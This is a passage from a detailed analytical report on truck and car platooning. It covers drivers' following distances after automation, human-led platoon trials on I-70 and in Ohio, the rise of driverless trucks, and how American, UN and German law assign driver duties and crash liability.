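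The car ahead sped away when the automation ended, so these drivers had to close up to a distance they liked, whereas Zhang's truck drivers may only have been slow to drop back from 8 m. Headways in the control group grew over time, so a long drive is unlikely to have caused the shorter headways. However, the control group was tested later and in a different simulator, which makes the comparison weaker than one with random assignment.

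Lane keeping also became less steady. The standard deviation of the car's position in its lane rose from 18 to 22 cm, an effect of 0.9 standard deviations. But it rose about as much in the control group, so time at the wheel explains the change better than automation does.

Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, found the same effect on headway in a simulated town. Drivers followed more closely after automation than in an initial manual drive, and the change was greater after a 0.5-second automated headway than after a 1.5-second one. The study had no control group, so practice may have contributed to the overall change. Practice cannot easily explain the difference between the two headways, because the order of the headways varied between drivers. Drivers did not seem to notice that they were following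 more closely.

The effect has two main explanations. One is sensory, since a 50 m gap looks generous after a driver has looked at an 8 m gap for 20 minutes. The other is that drivers learn from nothing bad happening at 8 m, so a short gap now seems safe. If the cause is sensory, drivers who watch the gap should show a larger effect than those who don't.

The evidence on this is mixed. Truck drivers in both of Zhang's experiments kept shorter headways after watching the road than after resting with closed eyes. In the second experiment, drivers who had watched the road or used the tablet still kept shorter headways two minutes after the handover than in manual driving. But Louw and colleagues found no difference in average headway between drivers who were free to watch the road and those doing a task on a screen. Zhang's resting drivers may also have left more room because they felt less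 sure of the situation, an explanation that doesn't involve getting used to a gap.

The effect was not clear on a real motorway. In the A9 truck trials, as Zhang summarises them, headways did not differ significantly before and after platooning, although drivers kept to their lane less steadily afterwards. Changes in the surrounding traffic could have hidden an effect on headway. The trials also used longer gaps (0.6 or 0.9 seconds) than the 2014 simulator study, and the results from Louw and colleagues suggest that longer gaps influence later driving less.

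Pipkorn and colleagues found only small aftereffects on their test track, mainly slightly higher speeds and stronger acceleration. However, their automation kept a headway of 2.5 seconds, so drivers had no short gap to get used to. The study is reassuring about steering after a handover but provides little evidence about the headway drivers keep after leaving a platoon.

Drivers seem likely to follow too closely for a while after platooning at very short gaps, but this is doubtful after longer gaps. The lead vehicles in the 2014 study and in Zhang's experiments represented human-driven ones, but an automated leader should make no difference if the habit comes from the size of the gap. Drivers do not seem to notice that they are following more closely, so telling them about it in training may not be enough. A headway display or warning that stays on for the first 10 km after the platoon would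 cover the period in which drivers in the 2014 study returned to their earlier distance.

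## The reverse arrangement, with a human driver in front

In a human-led platoon, a person drives the first truck and the trucks behind steer, accelerate and brake automatically. Developers eventually want no one on board the following trucks, so that one driver can move two or more loads. ENSEMBLE designed its autonomous function this way but never built it. In April 2025, a pair of American trucks began hauling customers' freight in a version of this arrangement, although both cabs still had a driver.

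### What the lead driver takes on

When every truck has a driver, the lead driver does little more than drive normally. The driver of the second truck steers, watches for cars about to cut in, and can break up the platoon early to let traffic merge, according to Auburn University's *Demonstration and Assessment of Highway/Vehicle Safety Factors for Automated Followers*, a 2019 application for a federal grant. If the second cab is empty, its automation has to respond to cars that cut in, and the lead driver has to look ahead for both trucks.

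Changing lanes becomes harder. Auburn expected commercial platoons to keep gaps of 12 to 20 m. Two American trucks, each about 21 m long, take up 54 m of road with a 12 m gap. At 65 mph, a second truck that repeats the leader's path exactly starts to change lanes about 1.1 seconds after the leader. The lead driver therefore needs a space in the next lane that is long enough for both trucks and stays open until the second one has moved over.

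The lead driver also chooses the speed for every truck and should leave more room ahead than when driving alone, in case the follower has weaker brakes.

Auburn proposed putting a sensor and a radio on a 20-foot mast beside the slip road to help with merging traffic. The equipment would detect approaching vehicles and send their movements to the trucks, so that the lead driver or the automation could change speed or lane in time. The team expected this to matter much more when nobody is in the second truck, because a person there could adapt to the traffic.

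Someone also has to notice problems with the second truck. A driver in that truck might smell hot brakes or feel a tyre fail, but if the cab is empty, noticing them depends on sensors and the lead driver's mirrors. Checking the mirrors takes the lead driver's attention from the road ahead, as it did for lead drivers on the A9 even though the truck behind had a driver.

Ending the link is a bigger decision too, because it may leave an empty truck standing on the hard shoulder or in a lane.

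### The I-70 trucks

The American pair ran on Interstate 70 between Columbus, Ohio, and Indianapolis, Indiana. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Ohio and Indiana Deploy Partially Automated Trucks on Interstate 70* describes the launch, which was part of an $8.8 million project by the two states. The trucks carried freight for EASE Logistics, a trucking company. Kratos Defense supplied the link, which it first developed for military convoys.

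The lead truck sends its satellite position to the second truck, which follows the same path and matches its speed. Cameras and other sensors allow the second truck to slow down or stop if something comes between the two. The trucks drive closer together than usual, so purple lights on the cabs show police that they are linked. The announcement does not give the distance between them.

Both trucks had professional drivers, whom EASE required to complete 260 hours of training. Either driver could switch the system off, according to Trucking Dive. In WYSU's *An automated semi-truck is being tested on I-70* (2025), Breanna Badanes, a spokesperson for the state's transport technology office, DriveOhio, said that the second truck's wheel turns by itself while its driver watches the surroundings, ready to brake, switch the system off and take over. That is the duty of a Level 2 driver, so the person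 behind must still supervise even when a human drives the lead truck.

EASE Logistics' *I-70 Truck Automation Corridor* states that the system can also run with nobody in the second truck, but that this deployment would not test that capability. The company gives the system's reaction time as 0.3 seconds, during which a truck travels about 9 m at 70 mph. Auburn gives a reaction time of less than 0.1 seconds for systems that control only the follower's speed. EASE's figure needs independent confirmation, especially because the same page describes a truck stopping from 70 to 75 mph within 60 yards (55 m). A truck braking at 6 m/s² from 70 mph needs 82 m to stop, excluding reaction time.

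The drivers did not use the link when leaving the highway, in work zones or anywhere else they might expect surprises. But Badanes said the plan for bad weather was to leave it on and have the drivers stay extra alert. ENSEMBLE instead expected its drivers to widen the gap or leave the platoon. The I-70 plan makes sense as a test, since the states wanted to know how well the technology works in a Midwestern winter. It would be doubtful as routine practice, because drivers cannot simply decide to be more alert after an hour of watching.

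By July 2025, the trucks had covered more than 2,700 miles in platooning mode, in nearly 50 hours, and made nearly 50 deliveries, according to DriveOhio (2025). They were linked for almost half the miles of their trips, according to Bremer and Failla in *Driving Change*, a presentation by DriveOhio and EASE. That works out to about 5,400 miles of trips, equivalent to about 15 of the planned 356-mile round trips in three months, although the plan was for one a day.

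Bremer and Failla also report 8.88 miles per gallon with the link on and 7.86 with it off, or about 11 percent less fuel per mile. This probably overstates the benefit, because the drivers switched the link off at exits and in work zones, where slowing down and speeding up burns extra fuel anyway. The presentation mentions no correction for this.

The deployment was due to end in spring 2026. DriveOhio does not appear to have published an evaluation, so it is still unclear how often the second driver had to step in or how the system performed in snow.

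### An earlier pair in Ohio

EASE had already run another human-led pair, from September 2023 to February 2024, with a prototype system from Bosch. The *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) describes these trucks in much more detail. The second truck kept its distance automatically and helped with steering, but its driver was always responsible. The target gap was usually 1.7 seconds, so the trucks were no closer together than with ordinary ACC.

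The trucks drove 43,713 miles in total. The system was on for 11,486 of those miles, but the trucks were linked for only 5,050, or 12 percent of the total. The evaluation's figure of 26 percent for time spent "actively platooning" includes all the miles driven with the system on, whether or not the trucks were linked.

Those 5,050 miles were driven in 1,371 separate spells averaging 3.7 miles. The longest lasted 36 minutes. Bosch had set the prototype to return control to the drivers readily, and they complained that it sometimes disconnected for no reason. The trial therefore provides little evidence about long, uneventful supervision. It does suggest that a prototype can require many takeovers, though most were presumably easy at such a long gap.

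The system recorded 332 cut-ins, about one every 15 linked miles, mostly around Columbus. On average, the vehicle that cut in was just under 40 m ahead of the following truck. In track tests, the following truck had dropped back by itself when a vehicle cut in, but the project team told the drivers to disconnect at every cut-in. Some of the 332 were probably not cut-ins, because the system recorded one whenever its radar and the lead truck's satellite position disagreed, which could also happen when one of the trucks changed lanes.

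The following truck entered its collision avoidance mode six times. Two of these were proper responses to sudden braking ahead, but in the other four the system misclassified a passing vehicle as one too close in front. Four false alarms out of six is a poor ratio, although the evaluation treats the low total as a good result. Without a driver to override unnecessary braking, the truck would have to detect its own error while traffic closed in behind.

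The trucks had no safety incidents in 11,486 miles, but ordinary trucks also rarely crash over that distance. The drivers said the technology made driving less stressful. They also reported that the radar picked up guardrails and bridge supports, and asked for an alert when platooning was not working.

EASE's managers said that with a larger fleet they would put their more skilled drivers in front and use the second truck to train less experienced ones. Putting skilled drivers in front is sensible given what the lead driver has to do, but training novices in the second truck is riskier because a sudden takeover is hardest there.

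### Why keep a person in front?

The main argument for human-led platoons is that people handle unusual situations better than automation does. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) detail this argument in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*. They accept that automated trucks can drive well on ordinary highways, but point to confusing roadworks, debris, faded lane markings and snow as remaining problems. An experienced driver can often work out what to do in these cases, and the trucks behind can benefit from that driver's decisions.

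When a human drives the lead truck, the following trucks have an easier task, as in ENSEMBLE's design. In snow, for example, a following truck in the I-70 system doesn't have to find the lane markings, because it repeats the leader's path by satellite positioning. It still has to brake and steer on the same ice, perhaps with a different load than the leader's.

Lu and colleagues consider remote roads another good use, because maps and radio coverage there are often poor and help may be far away. They also argue that the followers need not always depend on a leader. The trucks could learn to drive in a platoon, where the task is simpler, and later drive alone. In the meantime, a visible driver in front might reassure the public.

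The paper by Lu and colleagues contains no data from platoons. Its new evidence is a count of 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026. They attribute 31 of the crashes (58.5 percent) mainly to the truck driver, with causes such as fatigue, speeding and following too closely. They use this as a reason to automate trucks, but it also weakens the paper's conclusion, because the lead driver of a platoon would be subject to the same failings.

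The count does not establish the opposite conclusion either. The crashes came from official investigations and news reports, so it leaves out the times when a driver prevented a crash. It also includes no comparison with automated trucks on similar roads.

Lu and colleagues also describe the lead driver as a backup for when the automation fails. The driver can serve as a backup for decisions about the road ahead, but much less well for a fault in the second truck, which the driver may not notice and, at a gap of 12 m, could hardly correct in time.

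### One driver's mistakes and fatigue

A truck that copies its leader also copies the leader's mistakes. If the lead driver drifts onto the shoulder or takes a bend too fast, the second truck does the same about a second later. ENSEMBLE tried to limit this by making each following truck responsible for its own safety. But a follower can reject a bad decision only if it can detect one. That requires much of the perception that the human leader was supposed to make unnecessary, so improving a follower's ability to check its leader also reduces its need for one.

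The lead driver's tiredness would matter more for the same reason, but researchers know little about it. Auburn noted in its application that much of the research on platooning had used simulators or studied the following drivers. The A9 trials included lead drivers, but none was responsible for a truck with no one in it.

Auburn planned to test this on its own track and on rural highways in Alabama and Mississippi. Before and after each drive, and during breaks, lead drivers would take a three-minute reaction test and rate their sleepiness and workload. During the drive, the researchers would record eye movements, posture, heart rate and muscle activity. The drivers would have no display about the trucks behind and no fatigue warnings, so that the team could first measure how they managed without help. That would have been a good starting point, but on public roads the second truck would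 still have carried a safety driver and a co-driver, and a lead driver who knows they are there may worry less about that truck.

A human leader also limits the savings. The whole platoon has to stop when the lead driver reaches the legal limit on working hours, which is why the I-70 trucks were restricted to one trip a day. With no one in the second truck, one driver could move two loads. The I-70 deployment used two drivers for two loads, so it saved fuel but no labour.

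### Trucks that need no leader

In 2019, automated followers looked like the quicker route to driverless freight. Auburn expected platoons with a driver in every truck to reach the American market that year, and thought fully self-driving trucks might take many years to arrive in significant numbers. Peloton Technology, which supported Auburn's application, announced plans that year for a driverless truck that would follow a human-driven one. The company had already missed its 2017 and 2018 targets for selling a simpler system in which both drivers steered, and it closed in 2021, before the driverless follower reached the market.

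Peloton's failure is weak evidence against the idea, because companies working on trucks that drive alone also failed. Lu and colleagues list Starsky Robotics (2020), Embark (2023) and TuSimple (2024). But some of the surviving companies have since made progress that human-led platoons have not matched.

Aurora is the furthest ahead on public highways. It started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the trucks' manufacturer. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aimed to be producing trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) reports that by June, Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles and the haulage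 company Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks. The mileage figure does not show how far the trucks drove with an empty cab. Mogg's *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (2026) reports that by October, some autonomous trucks on Texas roads had no backup driver.

Kodiak runs trucks without drivers in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region, but at the start of December 2026 it had not yet done so on long-distance highways. In September, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) reported that Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston route without the observer taking control, and that the company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the first driverless highway runs as upcoming. Kodiak's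 trucks between Fresno and Los Angeles also keep a safety driver (*Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026).

These trucks can in principle work longer than any human leader. Lu and colleagues report that Aurora's trucks for hauling sand in the Permian Basin should run more than 20 hours a day. On a busy Texas highway, a human-led platoon now competes with a truck that needs no driver. The case for a human leader is stronger where winters are hard or roads are poor, since most driverless trucks still keep to well-defined routes in mild climates.

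The Ohio and Indiana project has moved beyond platooning. Its second deployment consists of three trucks, each with a driver and driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking, according to Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026). S&P Global's *Einride and EASE Logistics deploy Level 4 autonomous electric trucks* reports that EASE has also put Level 4 electric trucks from the Swedish company Einride into trial service between EASE's warehouses in Marysville, Ohio.

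EASE has therefore used both linked trucks and Level 4 trucks, but in separate trials. None of the deployments described here put a supervising driver behind an automated leader. A company would try this arrangement mainly to save fuel, because it would still have to pay the driver of the second truck.

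## What the law requires of the driver

Traffic law normally forbids vehicles from following each other as closely as they do in a platoon. In the United States, each state sets its own following-distance rules. States that allow platoons exempt them on certain conditions, most of which assume a human in the lead vehicle.

### Following distance in the United States

The usual rule on following distance is vague. Indiana's *Following Other Vehicles; Distance Restrictions* (Justia, 2023) forbids following "more closely than is reasonable and prudent" for the speed and the road. Trucks often have a fixed minimum as well. Indiana's *Trucks and Tractor-Trailers; Following Other Trucks; Distance Restrictions* (Justia, 2023) forbids a truck on an interstate to follow within 300 feet (91 m) of another truck except to overtake. The Louisiana Legislature's *Following vehicles; exceptions* sets the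 minimum at 400 feet on highways outside built-up areas. At 65 mph, 300 feet is 3.1 seconds, so even ENSEMBLE's cautious gap of about 1.5 seconds would be illegal without an exemption.

Indiana exempts drivers in a platoon from both of its rules, but only in relation to other vehicles in the same platoon. Louisiana and Pennsylvania exempt every platoon vehicle except the leader. FindLaw publishes the Pennsylvania text as *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A. Vehicles § 8532. Platooning*.

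Texas instead kept its rule that drivers must maintain an "assured clear distance" that lets them stop safely, and in 2017 its legislature allowed them to use a "connected braking system" to help them do so. The amendment does not shorten the required distance. Read literally, the law still requires a truck driver following another truck outside town to leave room, if conditions permit, for a passing vehicle to pull in between them, which is impossible with a 10 m gap. The legislature presumably meant to permit platooning, but a court would have to stretch the wording to allow it.

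Some exemptions cover only certain vehicles. In Pennsylvania, only buses, military vehicles and motor carrier vehicles can form a platoon, according to PennDOT's policy page *Platooning*. A commuter using CACC at a 0.6-second gap gets no exemption there and depends on a police officer's judgment of whether the gap is prudent.

It is also unclear how long an exemption lasts after the radio fails. PennDOT defines a platoon as vehicles travelling at "electronically coordinated speeds". Without the radio link the speeds are no longer coordinated, so the exemption arguably ends while the truck is still at its platoon distance. Opening a normal gap could take more than ten seconds, and the Pennsylvania statute provides no grace period. PennDOT lists occasions when drivers must disengage, such as toll plazas, active work zones and vehicles needing to merge, but drivers can anticipate most of these,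 unlike a radio failure.

*Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning, 2019 Edition*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns for less regulation, argues that a state only has to exempt platoons from its following-distance rules. That exemption would make the short gap between vehicles legal, but it would not settle who must be on board or who is responsible after a crash.

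### Who must be in the cab

The table compares the rules for trucks in five states. The Texas row applies the state's general law on automated vehicles.

| State | Driver required in the lead truck? | Driver required in a following truck? |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Yes | Yes |
| Minnesota | Yes | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | Yes | Yes, except in one automated follower |
| Kentucky | Yes | No, since 1 August 2026 |
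| Texas | Not when a Level 4 system is driving | Not when a Level 4 system is driving |

In the first four states, a Level 4 truck can lead a platoon only if a licensed driver is behind the wheel. Of the five, only Texas appears to allow a supervising driver to follow a lead truck with no driver in it.

The State of Indiana's *Indiana Vehicle Platooning FAQs* states that a driver with a commercial licence must sit behind the wheel of every commercial vehicle, as on the I-70 trucks. *Truck Platooning*, from Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), has the same requirement. If the system malfunctions, MnDOT expects each driver to take control and drive as they would without it.

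Pennsylvania's statute allows one following vehicle to drive itself with nobody inside, but PennDOT's policy requires trained drivers in at least two vehicles, so a platoon of two seems unable to use that exception. The conflict has had little practical effect, because PennDOT lists no active platoons.

Kentucky used to require a driver in every truck in a platoon (FindLaw, *Kentucky Revised Statutes Title XXIV. Public Utilities § 281.764*). From 1 August 2026, the Kentucky Legislature's *House Bill 7* requires a licensed driver only in the lead truck. A separate rule requiring a human on board heavy autonomous trucks expired the day before, according to the Kentucky Legislature. A truck with no one on board can therefore drive alone or follow in a platoon in Kentucky, but it cannot lead one.

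According to LegalFix's *Participation in a vehicle platoon; conditions* (2019), Indiana also lets a person drive in a platoon only if its leader is authorised to lead. FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 9. Motor Vehicles § 9-21-22-2* allows "a person" to lead if that person or their organisation has filed a plan that the state has not rejected. This is hard to apply to a driverless car, which the rule on commercial licences doesn't cover. The company running the car might count as the person leading, but the driver behind has no easy way to check whether it has filed a plan.

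Texas has the clearest definition of an operator. When a system at Level 3 or above is driving, the system is the operator under traffic law. For a vehicle capable of Level 4 or 5, any ticket goes to the owner, or to a company that runs the vehicle under a state authorisation. A Level 1 or 2 system does not meet the definition, so the person supervising it remains the operator.

The Texas code leaves a gap at Level 3, where the system is also the operator but the provision on tickets does not cover a vehicle that can manage only Level 3. The code also defines the levels by the April 2021 edition of J3016, so a new edition would not change anyone's duties until the legislature amended the code.

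### The federal position

Federal agencies regulate vehicles and trucking companies, while the states control licensing and traffic law. *America Leads*, a strategy the U.S. Department of Transportation published on 3 September 2026, keeps this division. The strategy creates no binding obligations, as Fischer explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight.

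The most important rule for trucks is one planned by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies. It would adapt requirements written for human drivers, including those on licences and drug tests, to automated trucks. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the proposal was due in August 2026 but had not appeared when the Department of Transportation released its automated vehicle strategy. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the department was still working on its regulations in late October.

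Driverless trucks depend on the FMCSA's interpretation of its rules and on exemptions from them. The agency reads its existing rules as not requiring a human driver, according to FreightWaves' *DOT moves to clear the road for self-driving trucks*. In October 2026 it gave driverless trucks a five-year exemption that lets them use flashing beacons when stopped, instead of the warning triangles a driver would put out. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, reports that the drivers' association OOIDA questioned whether this is safe.

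None of this would exempt the driver of a Level 2 truck behind an automated leader from the ordinary rules on licences and working hours, because the planned changes concern vehicles that drive themselves. The strategy also does not make radio communication between vehicles a condition of deployment, so a driverless truck could meet every federal requirement without transmitting its braking data.

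### Countries that apply UN regulations

The driver's duties come from national traffic law. Many countries also apply common vehicle regulations under a 1958 agreement, but these set conditions for approving a vehicle, so they directly bind manufacturers. More than 50 countries belong to the agreement, including Japan and the members of the European Union, but the United States does not.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which control both steering and speed, as at Level 2. The driver remains responsible for driving, and the system must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them if not. CACC that controls only speed therefore falls outside this regulation.

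UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3. The driver may stop watching the road but has to respond to a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the system normally has to wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins an emergency stop procedure. Most of the truck drivers in Zhang's experiments took over sooner than that.

Neither regulation sets requirements for linked vehicles, and No. 157 effectively rules out close platooning. At 60 km/h, it requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m. At higher speeds, the system must follow national rules on distance. Fischer also mentions a 2026 UN global technical regulation, which American regulators helped shape, on how automated systems perform the driving task.

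The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 defines platooning. It calls for technical rules on a common data format that would let trucks of different makes form a platoon, but it doesn't divide responsibility between their drivers.

### Germany

Germany's traffic regulations (StVO) require drivers to stay far enough back that they can normally stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Trucks over 3.5 tonnes travelling faster than 50 km/h on a motorway must keep at least 50 m from the vehicle ahead, which is 2.25 seconds at 80 km/h. ENSEMBLE's support function would break this rule, and the A9 trials, which used gaps of 15 or 21 m, needed special permission.

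A driver using a Level 2 system has the same duties as any other driver. For Level 3, section 1b of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) allows drivers to turn their attention away from the traffic, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. A driver in a platoon could therefore be at fault for missing an obvious problem even if the system made no request.

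Since 2021, the Act has also allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each needs a "technical supervisor", who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre but doesn't have to watch it continuously. If the vehicle loses its radio link to the supervisor, it must bring itself to a safe stop. This rule makes sense for a vehicle travelling alone, but in a platoon, a radio failure in the leader could make it stop with a driver following 10 m behind.

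### A collision when the link drops

Suppose an empty Level 4 truck is leading a Level 2 car on a Texas highway. They are travelling at 80 km/h, 10 m apart, when the truck brakes at 6 m/s² and the link between them fails. The car's driver has 0.9 seconds to start braking, reacts too late and hits the truck.

Under the Texas statutes, the car's driver is its operator and had to keep a distance that allowed a safe stop. The collision suggests that the distance was too short, so the driver could well get a ticket. The driver could argue that the law allows connected braking to help keep that distance, and that 10 m was enough while the link worked. The statute doesn't settle whether that is a defence.

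The law treats the truck's automated system as its operator. An operator must signal to the vehicle behind before slowing suddenly, if there is an opportunity, and working brake lights would meet this requirement. If the truck broke a traffic rule, the company holding the state's authorisation would receive the ticket. The truck must carry a recording device and be able to bring itself to a safe stop if its automated system fails. These provisions don't require a recorder in the Level 2 car, so the best evidence may come from the truck. However, the truck's data might not show which messages the car received.

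It is less certain who pays for the harm, because how Texas's liability rules would apply to a platoon is a matter of legal argument. Under the state's Civil Practice and Remedies Code, the court or jury divides responsibility by percentage, and people more than 50 percent responsible for their own losses recover nothing. To prove a design defect, a claimant must show that a safer alternative design existed and that the defect caused the harm.

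The driver would argue that nobody could reliably brake in 0.9 seconds, and that the manufacturer should not have relied on a human backup at that distance. Good evidence supports this argument. ENSEMBLE abandoned a 0.8-second gap with a human backup for much the same reason. In the Federal Highway Administration's third experiment, far fewer drivers crashed with an alarm and automatic braking than with an alarm alone. A claimant could cite that result to argue for a safer alternative design, although those drivers had a longer gap.

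The car's manufacturer would reply that the driver had agreed to supervise and had chosen to follow so closely. That argument would be stronger with a 1.5-second gap, where an attentive driver has some chance of stopping. At 10 m, the only practical way for the driver to meet the legal duty was to refuse the gap before anything went wrong, and a manufacturer that offered it as a normal setting would find it hard to put all the blame on the driver.

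The liability of the company operating the truck depends partly on whether it agreed to be followed. If it offered the link and approved the 10 m gap, it probably had to consider how the truck's braking would affect the car if the link failed. If the car simply picked up the truck's broadcasts, the company probably owed the car's driver no more than it owed anyone else on the road. The company's liability is also unclear if the truck braked for an object that wasn't there, or if ordinary radio interference cut the link and neither vehicle was faulty.

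The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could separately investigate either vehicle for a safety defect and seek a recall. Fischer notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may count as evidence of such a defect.

**Compensation would be easier to get under German law.** The registered keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for harm caused by its operation, even without fault. The law presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this. A court would divide the loss between the two keepers according to how far each vehicle caused the crash. The following car's keeper would probably bear most of it because the car was too close. But German rules forbid the vehicle in front from braking hard without a compelling reason, so if the leader braked because of a false detection, its keeper could bear a substantial share.

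The keepers could still try to recover their costs from the manufacturers. A new EU directive on product liability will help some claimants, because it treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. It covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so older platooning systems remain under the previous rules.

An injured driver is in a weaker position than other victims because the keeper's liability without fault does not cover anyone operating the keeper's own vehicle. The driver would have to claim against the lead vehicle's keeper, prove fault or a defect, or rely on accident insurance.
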